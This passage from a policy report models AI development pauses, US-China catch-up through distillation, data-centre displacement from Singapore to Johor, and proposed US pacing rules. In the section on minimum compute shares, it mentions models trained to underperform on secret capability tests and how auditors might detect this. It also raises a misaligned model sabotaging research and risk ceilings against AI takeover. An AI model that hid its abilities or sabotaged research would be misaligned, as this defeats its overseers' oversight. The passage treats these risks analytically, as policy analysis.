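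Nobody knows the true value, but there are good reasons to expect it to be above 1. A lab that moves faster has less time to test each model before building the next. AI Impacts argues that time is most useful near the end, when researchers have powerful models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Spending 2.1 months instead of 2.9 in the upper half of the range reduces exposure to dangerous models, but also removes more than a quarter of the time for learning about them. A real lab would probably lose something by hurrying, which this calculation leaves out because the lab in it learns nothing.

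### Why a pause might backfire

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue more broadly against slowing technology. If risk depends on the current level of technology, people survive in the long run only by reaching a level at which the risk falls toward zero, and stopping before then keeps them in danger indefinitely. Returning to the world of 1924, for example, would mean living through the following century's nuclear standoffs again, though it might look safer for a while. Richer societies are also willing to give up more consumption for safety. In one of the paper's simulations, a ten-year jump forward raises the chance of long-term survival from 65 percent to just under 66. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

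This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but it is weaker against a temporary pause in frontier AI because it assumes that dangerous and protective technologies speed up or slow down together. In one example from the 2024 version, safety tools improve over time regardless of how fast the risky technology advances, and speeding up the risky technology can reduce the chance of survival to zero. A pause is more like this example if alignment research continues while frontier training waits. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also acknowledge that the effect of speed is ambiguous when the danger comes from developing new technology, and that their argument about richer societies assumes good policy.

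Bostrom (2026) raises objections that apply more directly to AI in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. A pause also prolongs exposure to the dangers of existing AI, some of which better AI might reduce. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI could advance explosively when the pause ends, in a world that has had no chance to adapt to weaker systems. In the extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary consumer hardware, where no government can control them.

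Bostrom would usually pause once developers have AGI, roughly AI with human-level abilities in all areas, but before they deploy it widely. Safety researchers could then test the real system and use its help, instead of studying only its predecessors. Bostrom expects a few weeks or months of very rapid safety progress, then about a year of fast progress, then several slower years. In his analysis, the best pause often lasts months or a few years, and in some scenarios it is worth hurrying to reach AGI sooner. He summarizes the strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." The pauses are short partly because he counts only people now alive, but his claim that researchers learn faster from the real system doesn't depend on that choice.

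Gan's model gives some idea of how much the timing of a pause matters. In the model, a lab pauses for 12 months, moves its compute for capability research to safety, and then follows its original path a year late. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its lessons last, pausing immediately is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If safety research instead becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff and half of the early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start is month 9.2. Pausing then leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for pausing immediately.

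Even under assumptions that favor waiting, starting early loses only about three points. Starting too late could lose far more, because three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. Nobody will know exactly how far along takeoff is while it is happening, so it seems better to err on the early side.

### Chips that nobody orders

Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate regardless of the restriction. In practice, a restriction also reduces the reasons to buy chips. Better models bring in revenue and investors, attract researchers and produce useful data, which help pay for or build the next model. AI Impacts argues that a pause weakens these feedback loops, making a full catch-up less realistic.

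We can use Gan's equations to work out how much this matters by varying how fast compute grows during a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff. The calculation assumes that after the pause, compute again grows fourfold a year and the lab gives half of it to capability research.

| Growth of compute during the pause | Takeoff after the pause (months) | Delay that remains at the end (months) |
|---|---|---|
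| Fourfold | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| Twofold | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| None | 18 | 12 |

A short pause seems likely to resemble the first row. Large data centers and chip factories take so long to build that most of the chips arriving during a one-year pause will come from projects already under way. Investors who expect the pause to end on schedule have little reason to cancel later projects, especially if developers can still sell their existing models. A restriction would discourage much more investment if it lasted several years, had no end date, or limited the chips themselves.

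A short training pause with a fixed end date is probably the easiest restriction to pass, but developers would make up more of the delay afterward than they would after a longer or stricter one. To preserve the full delay, the law would have to keep limiting capability research after the pause ended.

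## How fast a rival catches up when the leader slows

How long the United States could slow down alone depends on how soon China would catch up. Most reports give the raw lead, which is how many months ago the leader reached the follower's current capability. A government planning a pause needs to know the catch-up time instead, which is how many months the follower would take to reach the leader's level if the leader stopped today.

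### Measuring the gap

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government office, tests Chinese models on its own servers. In May, CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. Using a method from research on school exams, CAISI gives many models the same tasks and fits one capability score to each model and one difficulty score to each task, so that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the two. The lag is roughly the time since American models reached the same score. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5 from eight months earlier, while the newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

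The measured gap depends heavily on the choice of tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked only about two months behind on the tests in DeepSeek's own report. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and they included two that developers could hardly have trained on. In one of these, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two models were nearly equal in competition mathematics, but both solved almost every problem, so the test was too easy to reveal a gap.

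Epoch AI found, using its own capability index, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, and by seven on average. The gap seems to have narrowed in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was on a par with an American one from December, a lag of six months. The lag in hacking ability was four months. GLM-5.2 has open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so the gap between open and closed models is a rough guide to the gap between the countries. Epoch AI put the open-closed gap at four months on average for January to May. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated it at four to seven months, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder.

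News reports often give the gap as a percentage of test scores instead of in months. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cited Bloomberg Intelligence for the 6 percent figure, which was for June and compared with 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported about 3 percent in October. Even a gap this small is a poor guide to how far behind China is in time, because the lag also depends on how fast scores are rising. Epoch AI's four-month gap between open and closed models was eight points on its index, or about two points a month. If the frontier advanced twice as fast, the same eight points would be a gap of two months. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed that a model released in July by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI was six months behind, fewer than earlier Chinese models, but added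 that "the months are denser now," meaning that more progress happens in each one.

Rankings also shift with every release. In October Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on an index from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, three points below the best American model and two above several others (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put it 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, but reported that it had taken only 93 days to match an American one on another index.

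The gap also differs by task. Kimi K3 beat leading American models at building web interfaces, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But on British and American government tests of cyberattack ability, it scored 32.2 percent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Most of the recent estimates of the gap fall between four and eight months. They all compare released models, so they leave out any unreleased models that either side is using internally.

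### Why catching up takes longer than the lead

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, also puts the raw lead at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It argues that much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in the United States and from distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such gains, whether through publication, copying, theft or distillation, are called diffusion, and they taper off as the follower runs out of things to copy.

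Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, turns this argument into a formula. Let G be the capability gap, let a be the monthly progress that the follower makes through its own research, and let δ be the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Once the leader stops, the gap shrinks each month by

a + δG.

The first term stays the same while the second fades along with the gap. If the gap was G₀ when the leader stopped, the catch-up time is

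T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

Here u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. If the follower had been keeping pace until then, both countries were moving at a speed of a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀ / (a + δG₀). Dividing one by the other gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

With no diffusion, the ratio is 1 and the follower catches up in exactly the raw lead. More diffusion means a larger ratio. A raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of 12 give a ratio of 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies nearly four times as much of the follower's progress as its own research does, or 80 percent of the total, and closes about 13 percent of the gap each month. From these values we can work out how the chase would go:

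| Months since the leader stopped | Gap remaining | Follower's speed compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 59% | 67% |
| 6 | 31% | 45% |
| 9 | 12% | 30% |
| 12 | 0% | 20% |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the rest.

Gan worked backward from the AI Futures Project's judgment to get the 80 percent figure, which nobody has measured. The figure changes a lot within the project's own range for the raw lead. For the follower to catch up in 12 months, diffusion must supply 94 percent of its progress if the raw lead is four months, but only 58 percent if the lead is eight months.

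The evidence on how much Chinese developers borrow from American models is mixed. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and Mowshowitz also thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 was somewhat distilled. After American companies and agencies tightened their defenses against distillation, Chinese developers went about two months without a major new model, which many people took as an admission that they had relied on it. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (She Zongming, 2026) treats the subsequent release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a counterexample, and reports that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's gains to its own changes in model design. A single model can't settle the question, because Moonshot may have collected American outputs before the defenses were tightened. A month later, the headline of Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat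 as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months and named the distillation crackdown as one of the causes.

A pause gains less time if diffusion matters less than the AI Futures Project thinks. Gan tests this in a fuller version of the model, in which the follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. With a raw lead of six months in each case, catching up takes 12 months if diffusion accounts for 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, 9.1 months at 61 percent, 7.6 months at 41 percent, and 6 months with no diffusion.

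The 12-month version also implies that, at equal capability, the follower's own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's pace, about what the leader could achieve with 1.7 percent of its compute. That looks low for a country whose developers design their own architectures and train models a few months from the frontier. A catch-up time of eight or nine months seems at least as plausible as a full year.

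### Slowing without stopping

A leader that slows down but keeps moving can stay ahead indefinitely, provided it moves at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader advances at a constant speed v, the gap drifts toward

(v − a) / δ.

When v is greater than a, this is positive, and the follower never catches up. When v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

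In the worked example, the follower's own research accounts for a fifth of the speed at which both countries were moving. The leader could therefore slow to a fifth of its old speed without ever losing first place. At a tenth, it would lose the lead after about 16 months. But even a slowdown that keeps the leader ahead shortens any pause it could take later. At half speed, the gap settles at 37 percent of its original size, and the time the follower would need to catch up after a complete stop falls from 12 months to 6.8.

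In the fuller model, the leader can stay ahead by putting less than 1 percent of its compute into capability research. The figure is low because Gan assumes that research speed rises only with the square root of compute, and because the follower's own research is weak. If the leader puts in only half a percent, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

A leader that pauses can fall behind and still win the race. In one run, the leader waits three years while the follower advances at full speed and passes it. The leader then restarts with far more compute and finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6, because the follower no longer has anyone to copy. This result depends heavily on the follower's weak research. Even if it held, a government might not accept a rival's temporary lead, since the rival could use that lead before either side finished.

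### How pacing rules perform against a racing rival

Gan then adds the dangers from *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, where an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe from the leader's AI alone. The follower starts six months behind, never slows down, and learns about safety half as fast as a leader at full speed. Either country's AI can cause the catastrophe. The last column drops the assumption, explained below, that the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes takeoff.

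| What the leader does | Chance of catastrophe | From the leader's AI | From the follower's AI | Chance if the follower's danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Races at full speed | 80% | 67% | 13% | 99% |
| Pauses 12 months for safety research | 29% | 19% | 10% | 94% |
| Pauses 12 months, all compute to customers | 71% | 53% | 18% | 96% |
| Moves a fifth of compute from customers to safety, without slowing | 57% | 41% | 16% | 99% |
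| Compute floors: 5% to capability research, 25% to safety | 41% | 11% | 31% | 86% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 49% | 47% | 99% |
| Research only with older models | 87% | 51% | 36% | 97% |

Most of the benefit of the 12-month pause comes from using the leader's compute for safety research. If that compute serves customers instead, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 80 to 71 percent, and the leader still loses its lead. Increasing safety research without slowing down does better than such a pause.

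Compute floors require a developer to give fixed shares of its compute to customers and to safety research. The best version cuts the danger from the leader's own AI to 11 percent, lower than the 12-month pause does. But the leader takes longer to finish, so the follower's AI has more time to cause harm, and its part of the danger rises to 31 percent. The catch-up time never falls below 4.5 months, so the leader keeps some room to respond, which it does not have after the pause.

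A monthly risk ceiling slows development just enough to keep the leader's monthly risk at a set level. A lag on research models allows developers to do AI research only with models from some months earlier. If the leader has no rival, both rules help a little, cutting its risk from 75 percent to 65 and 68 percent respectively. If it has a rival, both are worse than an open race, because they slow the leader mainly near the end of takeoff, when its models are most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, partly by copying, so two highly capable and dangerous AIs coexist for much longer than in a race. A pause at the start has the opposite effect. The follower catches up while the leader's model is not yet very dangerous, and the overhang then lets the leader get through the dangerous period quickly.

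This ranking contradicts the AI Futures Project, which considers a limit on risk the best kind of rule and wants most of the delay to come late, when stronger AIs can help with alignment. In Gan's version, late delay has no such advantage because safety research is equally productive throughout. Gan's ceiling also stays the same whatever the rival does, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax its limit if China accelerated. It guesses that such a rule could cut the risk from 75 percent to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead. The 97 percent figure is therefore a warning about regulators who look only at their own country's risk. The AI Futures Project concedes that spending time at lower capability levels may be better if companies can't prevent theft and distillation.

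The first four columns also make the strong assumption that whichever country finishes takeoff first ends the danger from the other, perhaps by using its AI to intervene. If the follower's AI remains dangerous until the follower finishes too, the chance of catastrophe after the 12-month pause rises from 29 percent to 94 percent, compared with 99 percent for the race. The leader has made its own AI safer, but the follower still goes through the same dangerous levels with little safety knowledge. If the follower learned about safety as fast as a leader does at full speed, the 94 percent would fall to 62. If it kept its slower program but also adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the chance would fall to 47 percent. A leader that pauses alone therefore has a strong reason to publish its safety research.

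These percentages come from an illustrative scenario and are not forecasts. The main inputs, including the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, are the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan chose most of the rest. If takeoff at full speed lasts 36 months instead of 18, the chance of catastrophe is 87 percent in the race and 49 percent with the best unilateral pause, which begins in month 14.8. The explanation for why late slowdowns can backfire is more reliable than any of the numbers.

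### Theft, restraint by the follower and a wider lead

Theft could cut the time a rival needs to catch up during a pause from a year to nothing, which the formula doesn't account for because it treats diffusion as gradual. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, doesn't need to rediscover anything. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against a determined state. Racing doesn't solve this, because China might then steal superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. The project thinks that slowing capabilities while rushing to improve security could even leave the United States with a larger lead at superhuman levels.

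A follower may also choose to slow down. The AI Futures Project raises the possibility that China would follow an American pause because it wants safe AI too. In Gan's scenario, a pause by both countries is barely better than a pause by one in the first year, with a 27 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29. But a leader pausing alone loses its lead after 12 months, while two countries pausing together can continue, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 7 percent after two years and 2.3 percent after three. They would have to trust or verify each other, which gets harder as compute grows. If the follower still poses a danger after the leader finishes, the chance of catastrophe with a two-year joint pause is 79 percent instead of 7.

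Because of the logarithm in the formula, catch-up time grows less than proportionally with the lead, as a follower that is further behind has more to copy. In the worked example, doubling the gap lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 16.4, and halving it shortens the time to 8.2 months. Making copying harder also gains time. In the fuller model, halving the rate of diffusion lets the leader pause for 15.2 months instead of 12, and the longer pause leaves an 18 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 29 percent.

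Gan also assumes that the leader's rules don't affect how fast the follower's own research grows. If those rules pushed money, chips or researchers toward the follower, every catch-up time above would be shorter. In the worked example, a 50 percent increase in the follower's own research would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to 9.7.

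## Whether restricted development moves to other places

A restriction can also fail through displacement, when restricted firms move their money, staff and projects to a place without the restriction. Suppose an American developer had to stop its large training runs at home and resumed them in a rented data center abroad. The American rule would have delayed the developer's work very little, even if no rival had gained on it.

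### What moves easily

Money moves abroad fastest, since banks and investors can fund a site in another country as readily as one at home. Developers can use chips abroad almost as easily, by renting them over the internet without relocating anyone. Where a network connection is too slow or too visible, people can carry the data. DCD's *The past, present, and future of Johor* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese AI companies flew suitcases of hard drives to Malaysia to train models on Nvidia chips there. Researchers can also move and take unpublished methods with them, though visas and family ties slow them down.

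Chip factories hardly move at all, because they take so long to build. Slow grid connections can also delay new data centers. One Malaysian builder put up a data center in eight months with prefabricated parts, but a large electricity connection there usually took 36 to 48 months. In 2023 the utility began offering data centers a 12-month track. Work that depends on state secrets stays where the government wants it, because the staff need security clearances and would break the law by taking the material abroad.

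A six-month pause can push work only into existing data centers elsewhere that have room, while a restriction that lasts several years gives firms time to build new ones. Long restrictions discourage developers from stockpiling chips to catch up afterward, but they are also the most likely to drive the work away.

### Singapore's pause and the growth of Johor

Singapore is the best-documented case. It was Southeast Asia's main location for data centers when its government began to worry about their use of land, water and electricity. According to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), Singapore had approved 768 megawatts (MW) of new data centers on state land in five years, up from 307 MW in the five years before. In 2019 the government told the industry it would approve no more for the time being. It passed no law, and DCD reports that it did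 not officially acknowledge the pause until late 2020. Firms could still finish facilities that already had permission, and by 2021 Singapore had about 1,000 MW in operation.

The Malaysian state of Johor lies across a causeway about a kilometer long from Singapore and has 26 times as much land. It had 10 MW of data centers at the start of 2021, according to w.media's *Johor*. By January 2025 it had 397 MW in operation, about half of what Singapore had taken a decade to build, according to *Johor-Singapore Special Economic Zone* (2025) by the consultancy DC Byte. Six months later, DC Byte's *SIJORI Growth Triangle* (2025) counted 487 MW in operation and 5,775 MW including all planned sites.

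At its earlier rate of approval, Singapore would have approved about 460 MW of capacity during the three-year pause, or about 580 MW if all 768 MW had won approval before the pause began. Johor had added 477 MW by July 2025, enough to replace between 80 and 100 percent of that loss.

Some of that growth would have happened without the pause. Land and power were cheaper in Johor, Malaysia introduced tax breaks for data centers in 2022, and demand for AI rose everywhere after ChatGPT was released that November. But the calculation leaves out the area around Kuala Lumpur, which took much of the early overflow. The clearest sign of displacement is that some of the same firms operate in both countries. In its reply, the ministry named Alibaba and the online retailer Sea among the companies with data centers in Singapore, and both later expanded into Malaysia, where Sea became a major tenant in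 Johor. DayOne, a developer based in Singapore, has raised 30 billion ringgit (about $7 billion) for its sites in Johor, half of it this October (Hsiao, 2026, *DayOne doubles Johor data center financing to MYR30 billion*).

The pause caused some delay. More than a year after it began, Johor still had almost no data center capacity, and it took until about 2025 to make up what was lost to the pause. But the industry did not return to Singapore when the pause ended. Singapore reopened applications in July 2022 and awarded only about 80 MW in the first round, according to *Four data centre proposals selected*, a release from its Economic Development Board. By January 2025, Singapore had 445 MW planned or under construction, compared with more than 3,300 MW in Johor. Plans overstate what firms will build, since most of Johor's sites were at an early stage and lacked land, power or some other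 requirement. Even finished data centers in Malaysia drew only 54 percent of their approved electricity this April, according to *Malaysia's data centres using only half of approved power, water capacity* (Choy, 2026).

Johor has since become more selective too. It banned two especially water-intensive types of data center late last year, and new projects must show where their electricity will come from. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) quotes a property analyst who is already seeing more inquiries about Thailand. The Indonesian island of Batam, also close to Singapore, had 8 MW of data center capacity in operation in mid-2025 and plans for more than 450 MW.

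Singapore restricted data centers to save its own land, water and electricity, so their growth in Johor did not defeat its purpose. A country that used the same restriction to slow AI would have delayed some data center capacity by a few years, but the industry would then have had a new center outside that country's control.

### Limits in American states

American towns, counties and states began restricting data centers on a large scale in 2026. They passed 173 moratoriums in June, up from eight in June 2025 (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). By August, most states had at least one city or county with a pause (Aton, 2026, *Coming to a county near you*).

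So far, local moratoriums on data centers have blocked too little to displace much development. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* summarizes a project-by-project check by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Excluding a separate pause in Texas, developers plan about 21 gigawatts in areas with moratoriums, but only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, are likely to be late. By comparison, the industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027. Most moratoriums don't cover the project's site, come after its permit, or end before they would delay it.

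The audit measured delays but did not check whether projects had moved to another state or abroad. Barnes (2026) predicts in *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?* that large technology companies may turn to Latin America. A developer that has already secured a site and a place in the queue for electricity has good reason to wait out a pause of six or 12 months.

If state limits become strict enough to stop projects, most of those projects will probably move to other states. The state bills differ widely in scope. One in Virginia would apply to data centers above 1 MW, while one in Oklahoma would apply only above 100 MW (Rockefeller Institute, 2026). Climate economists have studied the same problem in Europe. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) gives the example of a Dutch carbon price that cuts emissions from Dutch power plants by one ton. If the Netherlands then imports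 electricity whose production emits an extra ton elsewhere in Europe, total emissions do not fall. The market American states share is at least as closely connected as Europe's, and a developer can serve customers in New York from Ohio without their noticing. A nationwide moratorium would stop projects from moving between states but not from moving abroad.

### Leakage rates

In climate policy, the leakage rate is the increase in emissions abroad that a policy causes, divided by the reduction at home. Misch and Wingender (2021), in *Revisiting Carbon Leakage*, call it arguably a key parameter in debates over international climate policy. The same ratio works for AI, with frontier developers' compute in place of emissions:

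leakage rate = compute added elsewhere because of the rule / compute removed by the rule

net restraint = cut × (1 − leakage rate).

If a rule removes 1,000 MW of data centers and firms respond by building 300 MW elsewhere, the leakage rate is 30 percent and the net reduction is 700 MW.

The formula for lost months from earlier in the report converts this into time. Suppose frontier compute doubles every six months and a rule removes half of it once:

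| Leakage rate | Net cut in compute | Delay in compute (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 14% | 43% | 4.9 |
| 50% | 25% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 10% | 0.9 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

The table treats the replacement compute as available immediately. If it takes two years to build, the rule buys more time at first and loses it later.

For carbon, most estimates of leakage are low. Economists' models typically put it between 5 and 25 percent, with a mean of 14 percent. An OECD working paper on manufacturing, *How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade*, also finds an average of 14 percent, but a median of about 3 percent, because a few industries and countries leak far more than the rest. Small open economies and makers of basic metals have the highest rates. Eskander and Fankhauser (2021) studied two decades of climate laws and found no evidence that they had increased leakage.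 In rich countries, the long-run rate may have been negative, meaning that emissions elsewhere fell too.

These averages are probably too low for a strict limit on frontier AI. Most climate laws raise a firm's costs modestly, while a ban on large training runs would stop a frontier developer from doing its main work, giving it a much stronger reason to leave. Steel is expensive to ship, but a model trained abroad can serve customers at home within a fraction of a second. A limit on data centers in one country also doesn't close any chip factories, so the chips its developers can't install become available to buyers elsewhere. If those buyers have the electricity to run them, they could replace nearly all the lost compute.

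Other features of AI reduce leakage. Few places have hundreds of megawatts of power to spare, and a government that restricts training can also forbid the export of chips and model weights. A leader's pause may also slow work abroad, because followers have less to copy. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, a review of the evidence on carbon markets, finds that leakage is usually lower when a scheme covers more of the world's emissions. The United States has most of the leading developers, so an American rule would cover far more AI development than a rule in Singapore or a single US state. Leakage from a national pause of less than a year might well stay near the averages for carbon leakage. A limit on data centers that lasts several years in one small jurisdiction seems more likely to cause leakage closer to Johor's 80 to 100 percent.

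The leakage rate also doesn't measure who gets the displaced compute. An American developer that trains in Malaysia is still subject to American pressure. If those chips went to a Chinese developer instead, the rate would be the same, but the United States would have less time to pause.

### Rules by location and rules by market access

Singapore's pause and the American moratoriums apply to work done in a particular place, so a firm can escape them by doing the work somewhere else. A government can instead set conditions for selling in its market, wherever the seller is located. A carmaker, for example, cannot avoid a country's exhaust limits by moving its factory abroad, because its cars must still meet them to be sold there.

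A rule tied to market access is harder to escape than one tied to location. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer earns $50 billion a year, $30 billion of it in the country that makes the rule. Obeying would cost it $10 billion a year in slower progress, and moving its training abroad would cost $5 billion. If the rule is tied to location, the developer moves and saves $5 billion. If the rule is tied to market access, moving doesn't help and leaving the market costs $30 billion, so the developer obeys. The larger the market, the stricter the rule can be before firms prefer to leave, which is one reason for allies to combine their markets or even certify whole jurisdictions as safe places to train.

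Climate policy offers some evidence that applying domestic rules to imports limits how much restricted activity moves abroad. A border carbon adjustment charges importers for the emissions from making their goods, so a factory can't avoid the carbon price on what it sells at home by moving abroad. In economists' models, such charges reduce average leakage, the share of a country's emissions cuts offset by increases elsewhere, from 14 percent to 6 percent.

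For AI, the condition would have to cover everything a developer does, not just the product it sells. Otherwise a company could sell an approved model in the country while training a forbidden one abroad and using it only for its own research, where much of the danger during takeoff would arise. Regulators would also need a way to learn what happens in foreign data centers. This would be harder than checking a foreign steel mill's emissions, which is already difficult, because a training run is easier to hide.

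A rule of this kind also doesn't constrain developers that don't need the market, such as a military program, which has no customers to lose. A Chinese company with most of its sales at home could ignore an American condition, and users can download an open-weight model without buying it from anyone. Such a rule can keep American companies from moving their work abroad, but it does little to slow rivals already based there.

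## Pauses and pacing rules in one country

Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government could slow much of the frontier with a rule that no other country has to accept. In August 2026, a week after the employees' letter appeared, the AI Futures Project described four such rules in *How to pace the US frontier*: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research, a ban on using recent models for AI research, and a ceiling on risk. The group would start with the pause, which takes the least preparation, and work toward the risk ceiling, which it considers the best of the four if run competently. In between, it would use either the minimum shares or the ban on recent models, but not both.

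All four rules need auditors with access to a company's internal work. The AI Futures Project wants them to have about as much access as an employee, which METR has already had at Anthropic. Commenters on the project's post pointed out that this access is voluntary, so a company could withdraw it as soon as an audit might delay training. Bank examiners, by contrast, have a legal right to access whether or not the bank agrees.

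### A pause with all compute serving customers

The simplest rule requires developers to use 100 percent of their compute to run finished models for customers. Auditors check that the work is for customers, and any chips not needed for it sit idle. Nobody can train a frontier model, so capability stays at its level at the start of the pause, and the initial delay is as long as the pause.

A company could prepare by generating and storing training data. It could also have a friendly customer use its models to produce and grade practice problems, then buy the results. Or it could save its ordinary customers' conversations for later training. The AI Futures Project would therefore forbid developers from buying AI-generated data or training on customer data. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to catch cheating if the penalties were harsh. Engineers could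 still legally make models run more efficiently, which would give the company more usable compute when training resumed.

A bigger drawback is that safety research gets no compute either. In Gan's analysis of a race between a leader and a follower, a 12-month pause spent serving customers was far less useful than one spent on safety research. The AI Futures Project would like to reserve some compute for safety research even during a pause, but regulators would then have to distinguish it from capability research. The project regards the full pause as a stopgap.

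### Minimum shares for customers and safety research

The next rule lets some training continue. Developers must use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for improving capabilities. They can also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits.

Regulators would struggle to enforce the safety share directly, because much research improves both safety and capability, and a company understands its own work better than any inspector does. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the research. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would then be funding work that every competitor could use. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, without deciding what kind of research it was.

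Requiring companies to release everything would also weaken safety research, because they would keep their best models and methods out of the experiments and researchers would learn less about the systems that matter. The AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5 percent, small enough that little would be lost if companies misused all of it. Companies would publish results and code by default, but could withhold details such as a model's architecture if they got permission. The share would rise to 25 percent once the arrangement produced useful safety work without much capability progress.

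For its projection, the AI Futures Project assumes that the rule begins when AI fully automates software engineering. It also assumes that the published safety research improves capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, so capability research effectively gets 10 percent. Gan's model gives a rough idea of the resulting delay. If capability research gets a share s of compute instead of the half it gets at full speed, the length of takeoff in months, T, satisfies

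√(s / 0.5) × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 2^(18/12) − 1.

The right side represents the research needed to get through takeoff, and the left side represents what the company does in T months with the smaller share. The same calculation gives the time spent in each half of the capability range:

| Share effectively going to capability research | Lower half of the range (months) | Upper half (months) | Whole takeoff (months) |
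|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no rule) | 15.1 | 2.9 | 18.0 |
| 30% (all safety compute misused) | 17.8 | 3.2 | 21.0 |
| 10% (AI Futures Project's assumption) | 24.5 | 3.7 | 28.2 |
| 5% (safety work adds no capability) | 29.2 | 3.9 | 33.1 |

The rule delays the end of takeoff by about ten months, or by only three if companies divert the whole safety share to capabilities. More than nine of the ten months come in the lower half of the range. The AI Futures Project considers this the main weakness of fixed shares because it wants most of the delay to come late in takeoff.

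Regulators could raise the minimum shares if progress remained too fast. They would need to measure the capability of unreleased models, perhaps with a version of Epoch AI's index that includes some secret tests. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on AI research tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by using other AIs to review the company's training work.

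### Only older models for AI research

A government could limit which models do AI research instead of limiting compute. Under the AI Futures Project's version, developers could use a model to conduct or assist AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. A new model could not help build its successor during that time, which would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage research or train the next model to share its aims. Customers could use each new model before the company's own researchers did, giving society more time to respond. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a similar speed limit, which would require a wait before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

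This rule slows progress mostly at high levels of capability, where a new model differs most from a nine-month-old one. At full speed in Gan's model, a company finishing takeoff in month 18 would have to use the AI model it had in month 9, when it had covered less than a third of the capability range. The actual gap would be smaller, because the rule itself slows progress. The AI Futures Project expects progress to be faster at first than under the minimum shares, and slower later. It also expects the rule to matter most if takeoff would otherwise be very fast, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to oppose the rule.

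Auditors would have to examine what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. If the rule exempted testing, monitoring and safety research, a company could describe other work as one of these, so the AI Futures Project would drop the exemptions if companies abused them. A reader pointed out that it is also hard to say when training ends. Developers often keep adjusting a model after the main training run, and a company might claim that a heavily updated model was still the old one.

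### A ceiling on risk

The first three rules limit compute or the use of models, while the fourth limits risk directly. Several outside assessors would estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. Regulators would average the estimates, keeping each assessor's weight the same across companies, and each company's average would have to stay below a set limit.

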